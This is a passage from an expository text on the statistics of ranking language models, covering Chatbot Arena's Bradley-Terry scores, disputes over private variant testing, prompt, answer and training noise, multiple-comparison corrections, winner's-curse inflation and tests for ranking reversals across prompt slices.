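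These experiments only measure whether a ranking stays the same when scores are removed, not whether it is correct. Random removal is also the easiest case, because the missing scores are typical of the rest. None of the experiments removed scores preferentially from the tasks on which a system did badly, which is what happens when a model crashes or runs out of tokens on hard prompts.

With some scores missing, though, the two methods agreed on the top system in only 10% of trials on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and 52% on GEM, a set of text-generation tasks. Part of this disagreement would remain even with complete scores, because ranks ignore the size of each lead. A win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20. This is useful for GEM, which mixes measures on unrelated scales, such as answer length and vocabulary size, but it is a disadvantage for a single prompt set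 with one kind of score, where the size of the lead is meaningful.

### Leaderboards built on users' votes

On Chatbot Arena, almost all scores are missing by design, because only two models answer each user's prompt. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models by January 2024. The models stay anonymous until after the vote, and users can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad.

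The site fills the gaps with the Bradley-Terry model, the same one that developers use to train reward models. If sᵢ is the strength of language model i, its chance of beating model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The log odds of a win are therefore sᵢ − sⱼ. The fitted strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena then rescales them so that a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of decisive votes.

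The Bradley-Terry formula adjusts for the strength of each opponent. Suppose opponent X has a strength of 0 and opponent Y a strength of 1. If model A meets only X and wins 73% of the time, its strength is 1. If model B meets only Y and wins half the time, its strength is also 1. Ranking by raw win rate would put A far ahead, even though B had the harder opponent.

The strengths are fitted without a term for the prompt. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each beats the same opponent on 70% of chat prompts and 40% of coding prompts. If chat makes up 80% of A's prompts and 40% of B's, and the rest are coding, A wins 64% of its contests and B wins 52%. The fitted strengths then put A 86 points ahead on the site's scale, entirely because of the prompt mix.

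Chiang and colleagues weight the votes to give every pair of models equal influence. The site shows some pairs more often than others, partly because similar models need more votes to separate, so each vote counts in inverse proportion to how often the site picks that pair. This weighting doesn't change the mix of prompts within each pair.

Models are assigned at random, and users choose their first prompt without knowing which models will answer, so models that are on the site at the same time get similar prompts on average. Models from different periods can get different prompts, as in the earlier simulation in which one model dropped out. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, for example, Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

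Analysts with access to the votes can reduce the bias in the same ways as on an ordinary test. They can keep only the votes cast while both models were active, which resembles restricting a test to the common subset, or they can fit separate strengths for each category of prompt and combine them with fixed weights. Both methods leave fewer votes for each estimate. The second also needs contests in every category, which a retired model may lack.

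### When the two models are versions of each other

Developers often want to know whether a newly tuned version beats the previous one. A single strength estimate per model can predict this inaccurately, even when the prompts are balanced. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but the two models' results against other models implied only 60.3%.

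To measure this in general, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the difference in strengths by a factor k:

log odds that i beats j = k(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Unrelated models have k = 1 by definition. For two versions of one model, k was 1.37, which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. It was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. This is probably because related models have much in common, so the few remaining differences decide the vote more consistently.

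Differences in prompt mix do not seem to be the cause. Reweighting each pair's votes to match the prompts of unrelated pairs left the factor for versions at 1.37. Letting strengths vary across 20 topics did not remove the effect either, though such broad topics may miss finer differences between prompts. How ties were counted mattered more. The main analysis dropped them, but counting each tie as half a win for both models, as Chatbot Arena does, lowered the factor for versions to 1.19.

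The correction barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the finding is mostly about the size of leads. A developer comparing two versions should look at their direct contests when there are enough of them. Both versions answer the same prompt in each contest, so differences in opponents or prompt mix can't distort the comparison.

### Unequal sampling, retirement and private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also criticizes how Chatbot Arena chooses which models users see. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site. The paper reports the share of each day's contests that included each model from January to March 2025. The highest daily share was 34% for a model from Google or OpenAI, 22% for one from xAI, 17.9% for one from Meta and 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller company.

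If the Bradley-Terry model fitted perfectly, extra votes would make the estimate of a model's score more precise without raising it. But a model that is sampled often also gives its developer more of the site's prompts to learn from. Some prompts recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

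In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena acknowledges showing the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. It also objects that the paper puts open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, and says the true figure is 40.9%. This dispute is mostly about definitions. The paper counts fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from models that only have downloadable weights, at 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

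Retiring models threatens the ranking more directly, because a retired model has no contests with models added later. The Bradley-Terry model can still compare them through shared opponents, but only if the contests link all the models. If the models fall into two groups with no contests between them, or one group won every contest against the other, the data do not determine a finite difference in strength between the groups.

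The researchers simulated 2,000 contests among seven models with known strengths. The fitted ranking was correct when any two models could be paired, but four of the seven were in the wrong places when the pairings were restricted. The researchers also found that retirement affected 87.8% of models with open weights and 89% of fully open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, which would help readers decide how far to trust an old score.

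The sharpest disagreement is over private testing, which let developers try several unreleased variants on the site and publish only one. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, as does picking the checkpoint that scores best on the test prompts.

To show how noisy the scores are, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that the difference is within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from the error. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 10 points. With 27 identical variants and the same standard error, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

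Estimates of the advantage vary widely. The researchers report a simulated gain of around 100 points with ten variants in one passage and around 50 points with 20 in another. LMArena points out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, equivalent to a 51.6% win rate against an equal model, and expects this to shrink as new votes arrive. It also considers private testing useful for finding a developer's best variant, since a variant that is really better deserves a higher score.

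If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the operators planned to label its model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. A ranking based only on those new votes would remove the inflation. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the operators' first reply ignored the unpublished scores. Without the number of variants and their scores, readers cannot tell whether a high-ranking model comes from a developer whose models are consistently good or was the best of many attempts.

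## Testing whether a ranking is more than noise

A lead of a few points can come from chance in three ways. The evaluator may have drawn prompts that happen to suit one model (prompt noise). A model that generates text partly at random may have produced unusually good answers (answer noise). The training run may have produced a better checkpoint than the same recipe usually does (training noise). Which kinds of noise matter depends on which of the three claims described earlier the evaluator wants to make.

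| Claim | Prompt noise | Answer noise | Training noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A usually beats checkpoint B on these prompts | no | yes | no |
| Checkpoint A is better on the target distribution | yes | yes | no |
| Method A yields better models than method B | yes | yes | yes |

Evaluators often measure one kind of noise and treat it as the total. Rerunning a test measures only answer noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If each model always repeats its own answers, reruns show no variation. But another 100 questions of the same kind could easily put A ahead, because each model's count has a standard deviation of about 5 across such sets. A plot of test scores during training also misses this variation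 between question sets, because every checkpoint answers the same questions.

### Separating prompt noise from answer noise

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the chances that models A and B answer prompt i correctly. Wang splits the variance of the difference between their scores on a random prompt into two parts:

total variance = variance of (aᵢ − bᵢ) across prompts + average of [aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − bᵢ)]

Prompt noise is the variance in expected scores across prompts, and only more prompts can reduce its effect. Answer noise is the variance in scores among answers to the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. Its effect shrinks if each model answers every prompt several times.

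In an invented example, model A solves easy prompts 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, model B is 5 points worse on both, and a test has 200 prompts of each kind. A's lead is the same on every prompt, so a paired comparison has no prompt noise. With one answer per prompt, the gap has a standard error of 2.8 points from answer noise, so the 5-point lead is not significant. With ten answers per prompt, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the lead is clearly significant. Without pairing, the standard error would still be 2.3 points with ten answers per prompt.

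Wang gives similar figures for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at an accuracy of about 50%.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
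| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

If the true gap equals the threshold in the table, the result will be significant only about half the time. The true gap must be about 1.4 times the threshold to be detected 80% of the time, the rate used in the sample-size formula above.

Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise usually exceeds prompt noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error due to prompts was typically less than half of that due to answers. Comparisons of RLHF methods usually involve training runs that started from the same checkpoint. For two such runs, tested on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error due to prompts was about one sixth of that due to answers. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score of the gap between these runs from 1.7 to 3.5.

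Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce answer noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prompt noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise was larger at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. Miller explains why using true-or-false questions on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the answer noise but triples the prompt noise, which sampling more answers can't reduce.

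In Miller's example, at normal sampling temperatures, sampling two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the variance of a model's score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled. The analyst should average the answers to each prompt before computing the standard error, because ten answers to each of 400 prompts are not 4,000 independent results.

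Published tables usually omit the results for each prompt, so readers can't calculate the paired standard error of a gap directly. Wang found that it is often close to the standard error of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). In the earlier example with 500 shared prompts, this rule gives 2.2 points, while the correct value is 1.8. The rule underestimates the error when models are close to guessing, because there is then little overlap between the prompts they answer correctly. Wang tested only accuracy on checkable answers, so the rule may not hold for win rates.

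With enough answers, even a trivial gap between two models becomes statistically significant. If model A solves each problem 60% of the time and model B 61%, enough sampling will show that B is better, even if the evaluator decided beforehand that a one-point gap is too small to matter.

### Variation between training runs

A random seed determines details of a training run such as the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a training run with the same data and settings but different seeds. The benchmark stayed the same and the models always chose the most likely next word, so all the variation in scores came from training. This variation was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

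Training noise can also be small. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.4 to 1.1 points across repeated preference-tuning runs on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than prompt and answer noise would explain on one question-answering test, but fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

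*CaveBench* (2026) includes a comparison of two preference-tuning methods: SimPO, which learns from pairs of answers, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The researchers tuned the same starting model twice with each method and tested the tuned models on reconstructing sequences of one to six events.

| Method and run | One event | Four events | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
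| SimPO, run 1 | 87.4% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| SimPO, run 2 | 86.3% | 55.0% | 57.2% |
| KTO, run 1 | 85.3% | 35.0% | 47.8% |
| KTO, run 2 | 87.4% | 41.5% | 50.3% |

SimPO leads overall by at least 6.9 points for any pair of runs, well above the difference between runs of the same method. But on questions with one event, a developer with a single run of each method could have found SimPO ahead by 2.1 points or KTO ahead by 1.1. The two KTO runs also differ by 6.5 points on questions with four events, so a stable overall score does not guarantee stable scores on each type of question.

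If t_A and t_B are the standard deviations between runs of methods A and B, and each method has R runs, the standard error of the gap between the methods is roughly

√((t_A² + t_B²)/R + SE_paired²)

With t_A = t_B = 1 point and a paired standard error of 0.6 points, one training run per method gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Using ten times as many prompts reduces it only to 1.4, but using five training runs per method reduces it to 0.9.

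*SD-Search* (2026) trained two methods for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with five seeds each. They averaged 42.8% and 40.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points each, so the gap is nearly five times the standard error due to variation between training runs. *PRIOR* (2026), which also used checkable answers, ran GRPO three times from each of two SFT checkpoints. The average scores were 69.6% and 67.5%, and the same checkpoint led in every run. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and a t-test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.07. Both calculations treat the test questions as fixed, so they leave out prompt noise.

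### Prompts that come in groups

As noted earlier, prompts that share a user or a passage provide less information than unrelated ones, and the same goes for prompts made from one template. If groups have m prompts each and the correlation between scores within a group is ρ, the variance of the average score is multiplied by about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this formula on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each arithmetic problem from a template. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, so with ten variants per template the factor is 7.7, and 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates, compared with 2.7 when each came from a different template. The formula underestimated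 this increase by about a fifth, partly because 100 templates make up much of the available pool, so scores vary less from draw to draw.

For a ranking, what matters is whether the paired differences are similar within a group. If A leads B by the same amount on every passage, it doesn't matter that both models find some passages much harder. Miller's standard error for grouped prompts is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

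where c runs over the groups, dᵢ is the paired difference on prompt i, d̄ is the average difference and n is the total number of prompts. The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other.

The calculation is unreliable with few groups. Qiu tried the bootstrap, which redraws from the existing data many times to estimate how much a result varies. When Qiu redrew whole groups, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with tasks from two software projects. With one project, none of the intervals contained it. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly brought coverage back to 93% to 98% for average accuracy.

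### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of K models takes K(K − 1)/2 tests, and each test at the 5% level adds another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared significantly different in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, reduced this to about 4%.

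His comparison of six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, described earlier, has 15 pairs. Five pairs had p-values below 0.05, but only three were below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15, or about 0.0033.

The Holm correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the fourth-smallest was 0.009, above its threshold of 0.0042, so the same three pairs remained significant. One of them had a p-value of 0.0034 in the mixed model described earlier, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

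Five gaps were nominally significant with or without pairing. Pairing made the standard errors smaller, but the fifth-largest gap, 3.3 points, was significant even without it, and the sixth, 2.5 points, just missed significance even with it. Pairing does make a difference after the Bonferroni correction. With the unpaired standard errors implied by the published scores, only the largest gap would pass the corrected threshold.

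The correction should cover all the comparisons the evaluator intends to report. A developer who planned from the start to compare five new methods only with an existing one has five comparisons, not 15, and can use a threshold of 0.01. The developer cannot justify that threshold by picking the five most interesting pairs after seeing the results.

### Why the top score is too high

Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, as in the earlier examples of checkpoints and private variants. This winner's curse also raises the top score in an ordinary ranking. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The higher score averaged 51.5%, while the true accuracy of the model that got it averaged 50.3%. The worse model came first in 43.4% of the simulated tests.

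The highest score becomes more inflated as the number of close competitors grows. Spangher and colleagues' comparison of RLHF methods has eighteen rows and 200 prompts per task. If all eighteen had the same true win rate, near 65%, the highest score would be about 6 points too high on average with independent errors, and about 4 points too high with errors correlated at 0.5.

Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by redrawing prompts. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, each a language model with the software that runs it, and 500 tasks. The procedure is:

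1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all entries on them.
2. Record how far the winner's score on this draw exceeds its score on the full set.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.

Each draw uses the same tasks for every entry, which preserves the benefit of pairing. The draws are smaller than the full set because an ordinary bootstrap treats small observed gaps between nearly tied entries as real, although they may be due to luck.

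The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

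The correction can also subtract too much. In a simulation with a true gap of 10 points between two models, the winner's score was hardly inflated, but the method still subtracted nearly 0.2 points. Rescoring the winner on new prompts avoids the problem, and so would rescoring it with new votes on Chatbot Arena.

### From redrawn prompts to rank intervals

The same draws show how often each entry takes each place. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws and the third-place entry in 26.4%, with a tie for first counted as a fraction of a win. An entry's 80% rank interval leaves out the lowest and highest 10% of its ranks. For both leaders, it ran from 1 to 6.

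Xu and colleagues then group the entries into tiers. They start at the top and add the next entry as long as the intervals of all members share at least one rank. When they no longer do, they start a new tier. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier had 13 of the 173 entries. It grew to 15 with 90% intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%, so a tier means little unless the publication states the confidence level.

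AlpacaEval 2 separated its leaders better. Only three of its 208 models were in the leading tier, and the correction to the top score was about half a point. These results account for noise from the choice of prompts, with the published answers and judgments held fixed. Generating new answers, rerunning the judge or retraining the models would add variation.

### Small prompt sets

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. This approximation can be poor with few prompts. In simulations from *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), these 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 prompts, and less often with fewer. The ordinary bootstrap had the same problem.

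For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. With an observed accuracy p on n prompts and z = 1.96, it is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

They also recommend a Bayesian interval based on a prior in which every accuracy is equally likely. After S correct answers out of n, the posterior distribution of the model's accuracy is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

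| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 right | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 right | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |

The usual interval goes above 100% in one case and has no width in the other.

To compare models A and B when they were scored on different prompts, the evaluator can draw many values from each model's Beta distribution and count how often A's is higher. For shared prompts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that allows for the correlation between the two models' results. The sign test is simpler and uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. If A alone is right on seven prompts and B alone on two, A's lead is weak evidence that it is better, because nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 18% of the time.

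With grouped prompts, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size tested. The paper does not set a minimum number of prompts for the usual formulas. Its simulations included models with accuracies near 0% or 100%, where the approximation behind those formulas is worst, so win rates near 50% should cause less trouble. A z-score of 4 on 100 prompts is still strong evidence, but a z-score of 2 may not be. Large benchmarks have the same problem when evaluators divide them into slices of 40 prompts.

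### Reporting a ranking

Corrected pairwise tests also give rank intervals, without any redrawing. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. Mandujano Reyes's three remaining pairs give these intervals:

| Model | Accuracy | Possible ranks |
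|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | 1–4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% | 1–5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 1–6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 1–6 |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 2–6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 3–6 |

With the Bonferroni correction, all six intervals should hold together with about 95% confidence. They support much less than the full ranking by accuracy. The top model is clearly better than two of the others, but two models could rank anywhere from first to last.

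Xu and colleagues' grouping rule would put all six models in one tier, because every model's rank interval includes ranks 3 and 4. But Mistral-7B-v0.1 is significantly better than Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, so models in the same tier are not necessarily equal. A publication that uses tiers should also report the rank intervals and the paired differences with their confidence intervals.

The publication should also state the confidence level and the number of prompts, groups, answers per prompt and training runs per method. If each method had only one run, the publication should label the rows by checkpoint rather than by method.

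## How a change of slice reverses a ranking, and how to test the reversal

When all methods share the same prompts and slice weights, Simpson's paradox cannot occur, so changing the weights can reverse the order of two methods only if each leads on at least one slice. An evaluator who sees such a reversal needs to know at which weights the order changes, and whether the methods really lead on different slices or only seem to because of noise.

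### The weight at which two methods tie

In this invented example, methods A and B answer the same 300 chat prompts and 100 reasoning prompts.

| Method | Chat | Reasoning | All 400 prompts | Equal weight per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 70.00 | 60.0 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 66.25 | 62.5 |
| A's lead | +10 | −15 | +3.75 | −2.5 |

A ranks first over all prompts, where chat has 75% of the weight, and B ranks first when the slices count equally. If chat has weight w and reasoning has the rest, A's overall lead is

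10w − 15(1 − w) = 25w − 15

This is zero at w = 0.6, so A leads only if chat has more than 60% of the weight. In general, if A's lead is d₁ on one slice and d₂ on the other, the two methods tie when the first slice has weight

w* = −d₂ / (d₁ − d₂)

A value outside the range from 0 to 1 means that the same method leads on both slices.

With more than two slices, an evaluator can vary the weight of one slice and keep the others in fixed proportion. In the formula, d₂ is then the average lead on the other slices. Suppose the test also had a coding slice on which A leads by 2 points, and coding and reasoning always had equal weights. A's average lead on those two slices would be −6.5 points, and the tie weight for chat would fall to 6.5/16.5, or 39%.

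Publishing the tie weight lets readers apply the result to their own mix of prompts. A company that knows 80% to 90% of its users' prompts are chat can tell that A scores higher without knowing the exact share. If the share could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, the company should measure it before choosing.

### Gaps that differ in size and gaps that differ in sign

The slice scores are estimates, so the evaluator should check whether A and B really lead on different slices. Suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 on both slices. The standard error is then 0.5/√300, or 2.9 points, for A's 10-point lead on chat and 0.5/√100, or 5.0 points, for its 15-point deficit on reasoning.

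A common mistake is to test each slice separately and compare which leads are significant. If A led by 8 points on chat and 6 on reasoning, with the same standard errors, only the chat lead would be significant. That wouldn't show that A's advantage is limited to chat, because the two leads differ by just 2 points and that difference has a standard error of 5.8. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a treatment's effects in different groups of patients, and the tutorial *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* recommends testing the difference between the effects directly.

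In the original example, the leads of +10 and −15 differ by 25 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 5.0²) = 5.8 points, which gives a z-score of 4.3, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

That test shows only that the gaps differ in size. Gaps of +20 and −1 would also differ significantly, but B's 1-point lead is well within the noise, so it would be weak evidence that B is better at anything. A reversal requires gaps that differ in sign. Medical statisticians call a difference in sign a qualitative interaction and a difference in size alone a quantitative one. Richard Peto, who introduced the distinction in 1982, considered quantitative interactions common and usually unimportant, and qualitative ones rarer and important.

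*Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) discusses a trial in which the two tests lead to different conclusions. Surgeons cooled some of 1,001 patients during operations on burst brain aneurysms. Among men, 69% of cooled patients recovered well, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, 64% of cooled patients recovered well, compared with 66% of the others. The test for a difference in the size of the effect between men and women gives a p-value of 0.03, but tests for a difference in its sign give p-values above 0.2. Cooling may have helped men more than women, but the data do not establish that it harmed women.

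### Gail and Simon's test for a difference in sign

Gail and Simon published the standard test in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets* (1985). The null hypothesis is that the same method is at least as good on every slice. Let dₖ be A's lead on slice k and sₖ its standard error. The evaluator computes

Q_A = Σ (dₖ/sₖ)² over the slices where A leads

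Q_B = Σ (dₖ/sₖ)² over the slices where B leads

and takes Q, the smaller of the two. Q is large only if there is strong evidence for both methods, each on its own slices. For K slices, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual of a statistics program, gives a p-value equivalent to

p = Σ C(K − 1, h)/2^(K − 1) × P(χ²_h > Q), summed over h from 1 to K − 1

Here χ²_h is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom, the sum of the squares of h independent standard normal variables. The formula covers the case where false alarms are most likely, with A far ahead on one slice and the methods exactly equal on all the others. B has an even chance of appearing ahead on each of those K − 1 slices, so the number of slices where B appears ahead is distributed like the number of heads in K − 1 fair coin tosses.

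Setting p to 0.05 gives the critical values that Q must exceed:

| Slices | Critical value of Q |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 4.23 |
| 4 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 6.50 |

With two slices, a reversal is significant if the z-scores have opposite signs and both exceed 1.645 in absolute value. In the example, Q_A is (10/2.9)² = 12 and Q_B is (15/5)² = 9, so Q is 9, well above the threshold of 2.71. The p-value is about 0.001. A is better on chat and B is better on reasoning, at least for these two checkpoints.

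The overall ranking is much less certain. A's lead over all prompts is 3.75 points (standard error 2.5), and B's lead with equal weights is 2.5 points (standard error 2.9), so neither is significant. The data are convincing evidence that the order depends on the weights, but they give only a rough estimate of the chat weight at which the models tie. An approximate 95% interval for this tie weight runs from 33% to 80%. It contains every chat weight at which A's overall lead is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

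The test requires estimates that are independent between slices and roughly normally distributed, with accurately known standard errors. Slices that share prompts, such as overlapping skill categories, violate independence, and slices with very few prompts can violate the other two conditions. SAS computes each gap from two separate proportions, without accounting for the fact that both models answered the same prompts. In the example, this would raise the p-value from 0.001 to about 0.02. Held's R function *gailSimon* takes the gaps and their standard errors as inputs, so an evaluator can supply standard errors that account for the pairing.

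The choice of score can also determine whether a reversal is significant. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) reprints data that Gail and Simon used, which compare two treatments in four groups of patients. One treatment did better in three groups and the other did better in the fourth. If the score is the proportion of patients free of disease after three years, Q is 4.3, below the critical value of 5.43. If the score is the log relative hazard, which compares the rates of disease over time, Q is 6.5 and the reversal is significant. Both scores put the same treatment ahead in each group, but an evaluator who tried both and reported only one could choose whether the reversal was significant.

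### When the reversal may be noise

Now suppose A leads by 3 points on chat and trails by 4 on reasoning, with the same numbers of prompts and the same standard errors. The tie weight is 57%, close to the earlier one. A again leads over all prompts, by 1.25 points, and trails with equal weights, by 0.5 points.

| A's lead on chat | A's lead on reasoning | p-value, difference in size | Q | p-value, difference in sign |
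|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −15 | below 0.0001 | 9.0 | 0.001 |
| +3 | −4 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

The smaller gaps don't show whether the ranking reverses. A could be better on both slices, B could be better on both, or the methods could be equal. If the true gaps were +3 and −4, the evaluator would need about 2,300 chat prompts and 1,300 reasoning prompts to have an 80% chance of confirming the reversal.

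Opposite signs alone are very weak evidence of a reversal, because noise easily produces them. If two equally good methods are compared on two slices, there is a 50% chance that each appears to lead on one. With five slices, there is a 94% chance that each appears to lead on at least one. A claim such as "B is ahead on reasoning" therefore needs its own standard error, even when the overall comparison is precise.

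### How often the test misses a real reversal

A non-significant result does not show that one method is better everywhere. Suppose A is truly 5 points better on one slice and 5 points worse on another, and each slice has 400 prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the test detects the reversal only about 41% of the time, because the difference has to be significant on both slices. Raising that to 80% takes about 840 prompts per slice.

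Boos and colleagues found that the test often fails in medical trials too. Suppose a trial has ten equal groups and is large enough to detect a treatment's average effect 80% of the time. If the treatment harms two of the groups as much as it helps on average, the test detects the difference in sign at most 35% of the time. In one of their simulations with five groups, researchers would detect the average benefit 94% of the time and a difference between groups in the size of the effect 77% of the time, but a difference in its sign only 4% of the time. Boos and colleagues worry that researchers will take such a failure as proof that the variation is unimportant.

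One proposed measure of how consistent an effect is across groups divides the standard deviation of the true effects by their average. For prompts, the groups are slices and the effect is one method's lead over another. If the true leads on many slices follow a bell curve and the ratio is 0.5, the leading method is behind on about 2% of slices. If the ratio is 1, it is behind on about 16%. The evaluator first has to remove sampling noise by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed leads. Otherwise, noise from small slices makes a lead look less consistent than it is.

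Bayman and colleagues instead calculate the probability that an effect has opposite signs in two groups. In the cooling trial, their Bayesian model gave a 64% probability that the effect had opposite signs for men and women, up from 16% before they used the data. But the probability that cooling had a medically important benefit for one sex and an equally important harm for the other was practically zero. They counted an effect as important if it was equivalent to raising good outcomes from 65% to 75%. An evaluator of language models can do the same calculation, using as the threshold the smallest gap that would affect the choice of method.

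### Searching for slices

The tests above assume that the evaluator chose the slices without looking at the scores. Suppose instead that the evaluator sorts 800 prompts into 20 topics of 40 and looks for topics on which A and B differ. If the methods are equally good on every topic and the results are independent, the chance of at least one nominally significant gap is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The gap can also be large. With a standard deviation of 0.5, each topic's gap has a standard error of 7.9 points, and half the time the largest of the 20 gaps exceeds about 17 points. A developer who wants to show that method B has a strength can usually find a topic where B seems strong, then think of a reason for it.

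Gail and Simon's critical value rises with the number of slices, so the test corrects for searching within one list of slices, but not for trying several lists. If an evaluator divides the prompts by topic, then by language, then by difficulty, and reports only the division that gives a significant result, the false positive rate is above 5%.

The simplest remedy is to fix a few slices before scoring. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, a medical paper, likewise gives more weight to a difference between groups if it comes from a small number of planned analyses. When there are many slices, the evaluator can start with a single test for any variation among them:

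T = Σ (dₖ − d̄)²/sₖ²

where d̄ is the average lead, with each slice weighted by 1/sₖ². If A's true lead is the same everywhere, T follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 slices, T has to exceed 30.1 to be significant at the 5% level. Because this is one test instead of 20, the chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. A significant result does not identify the slices responsible, so claims about single slices still need a correction for many comparisons. With 20 slices, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, which requires a z-score of about 3.

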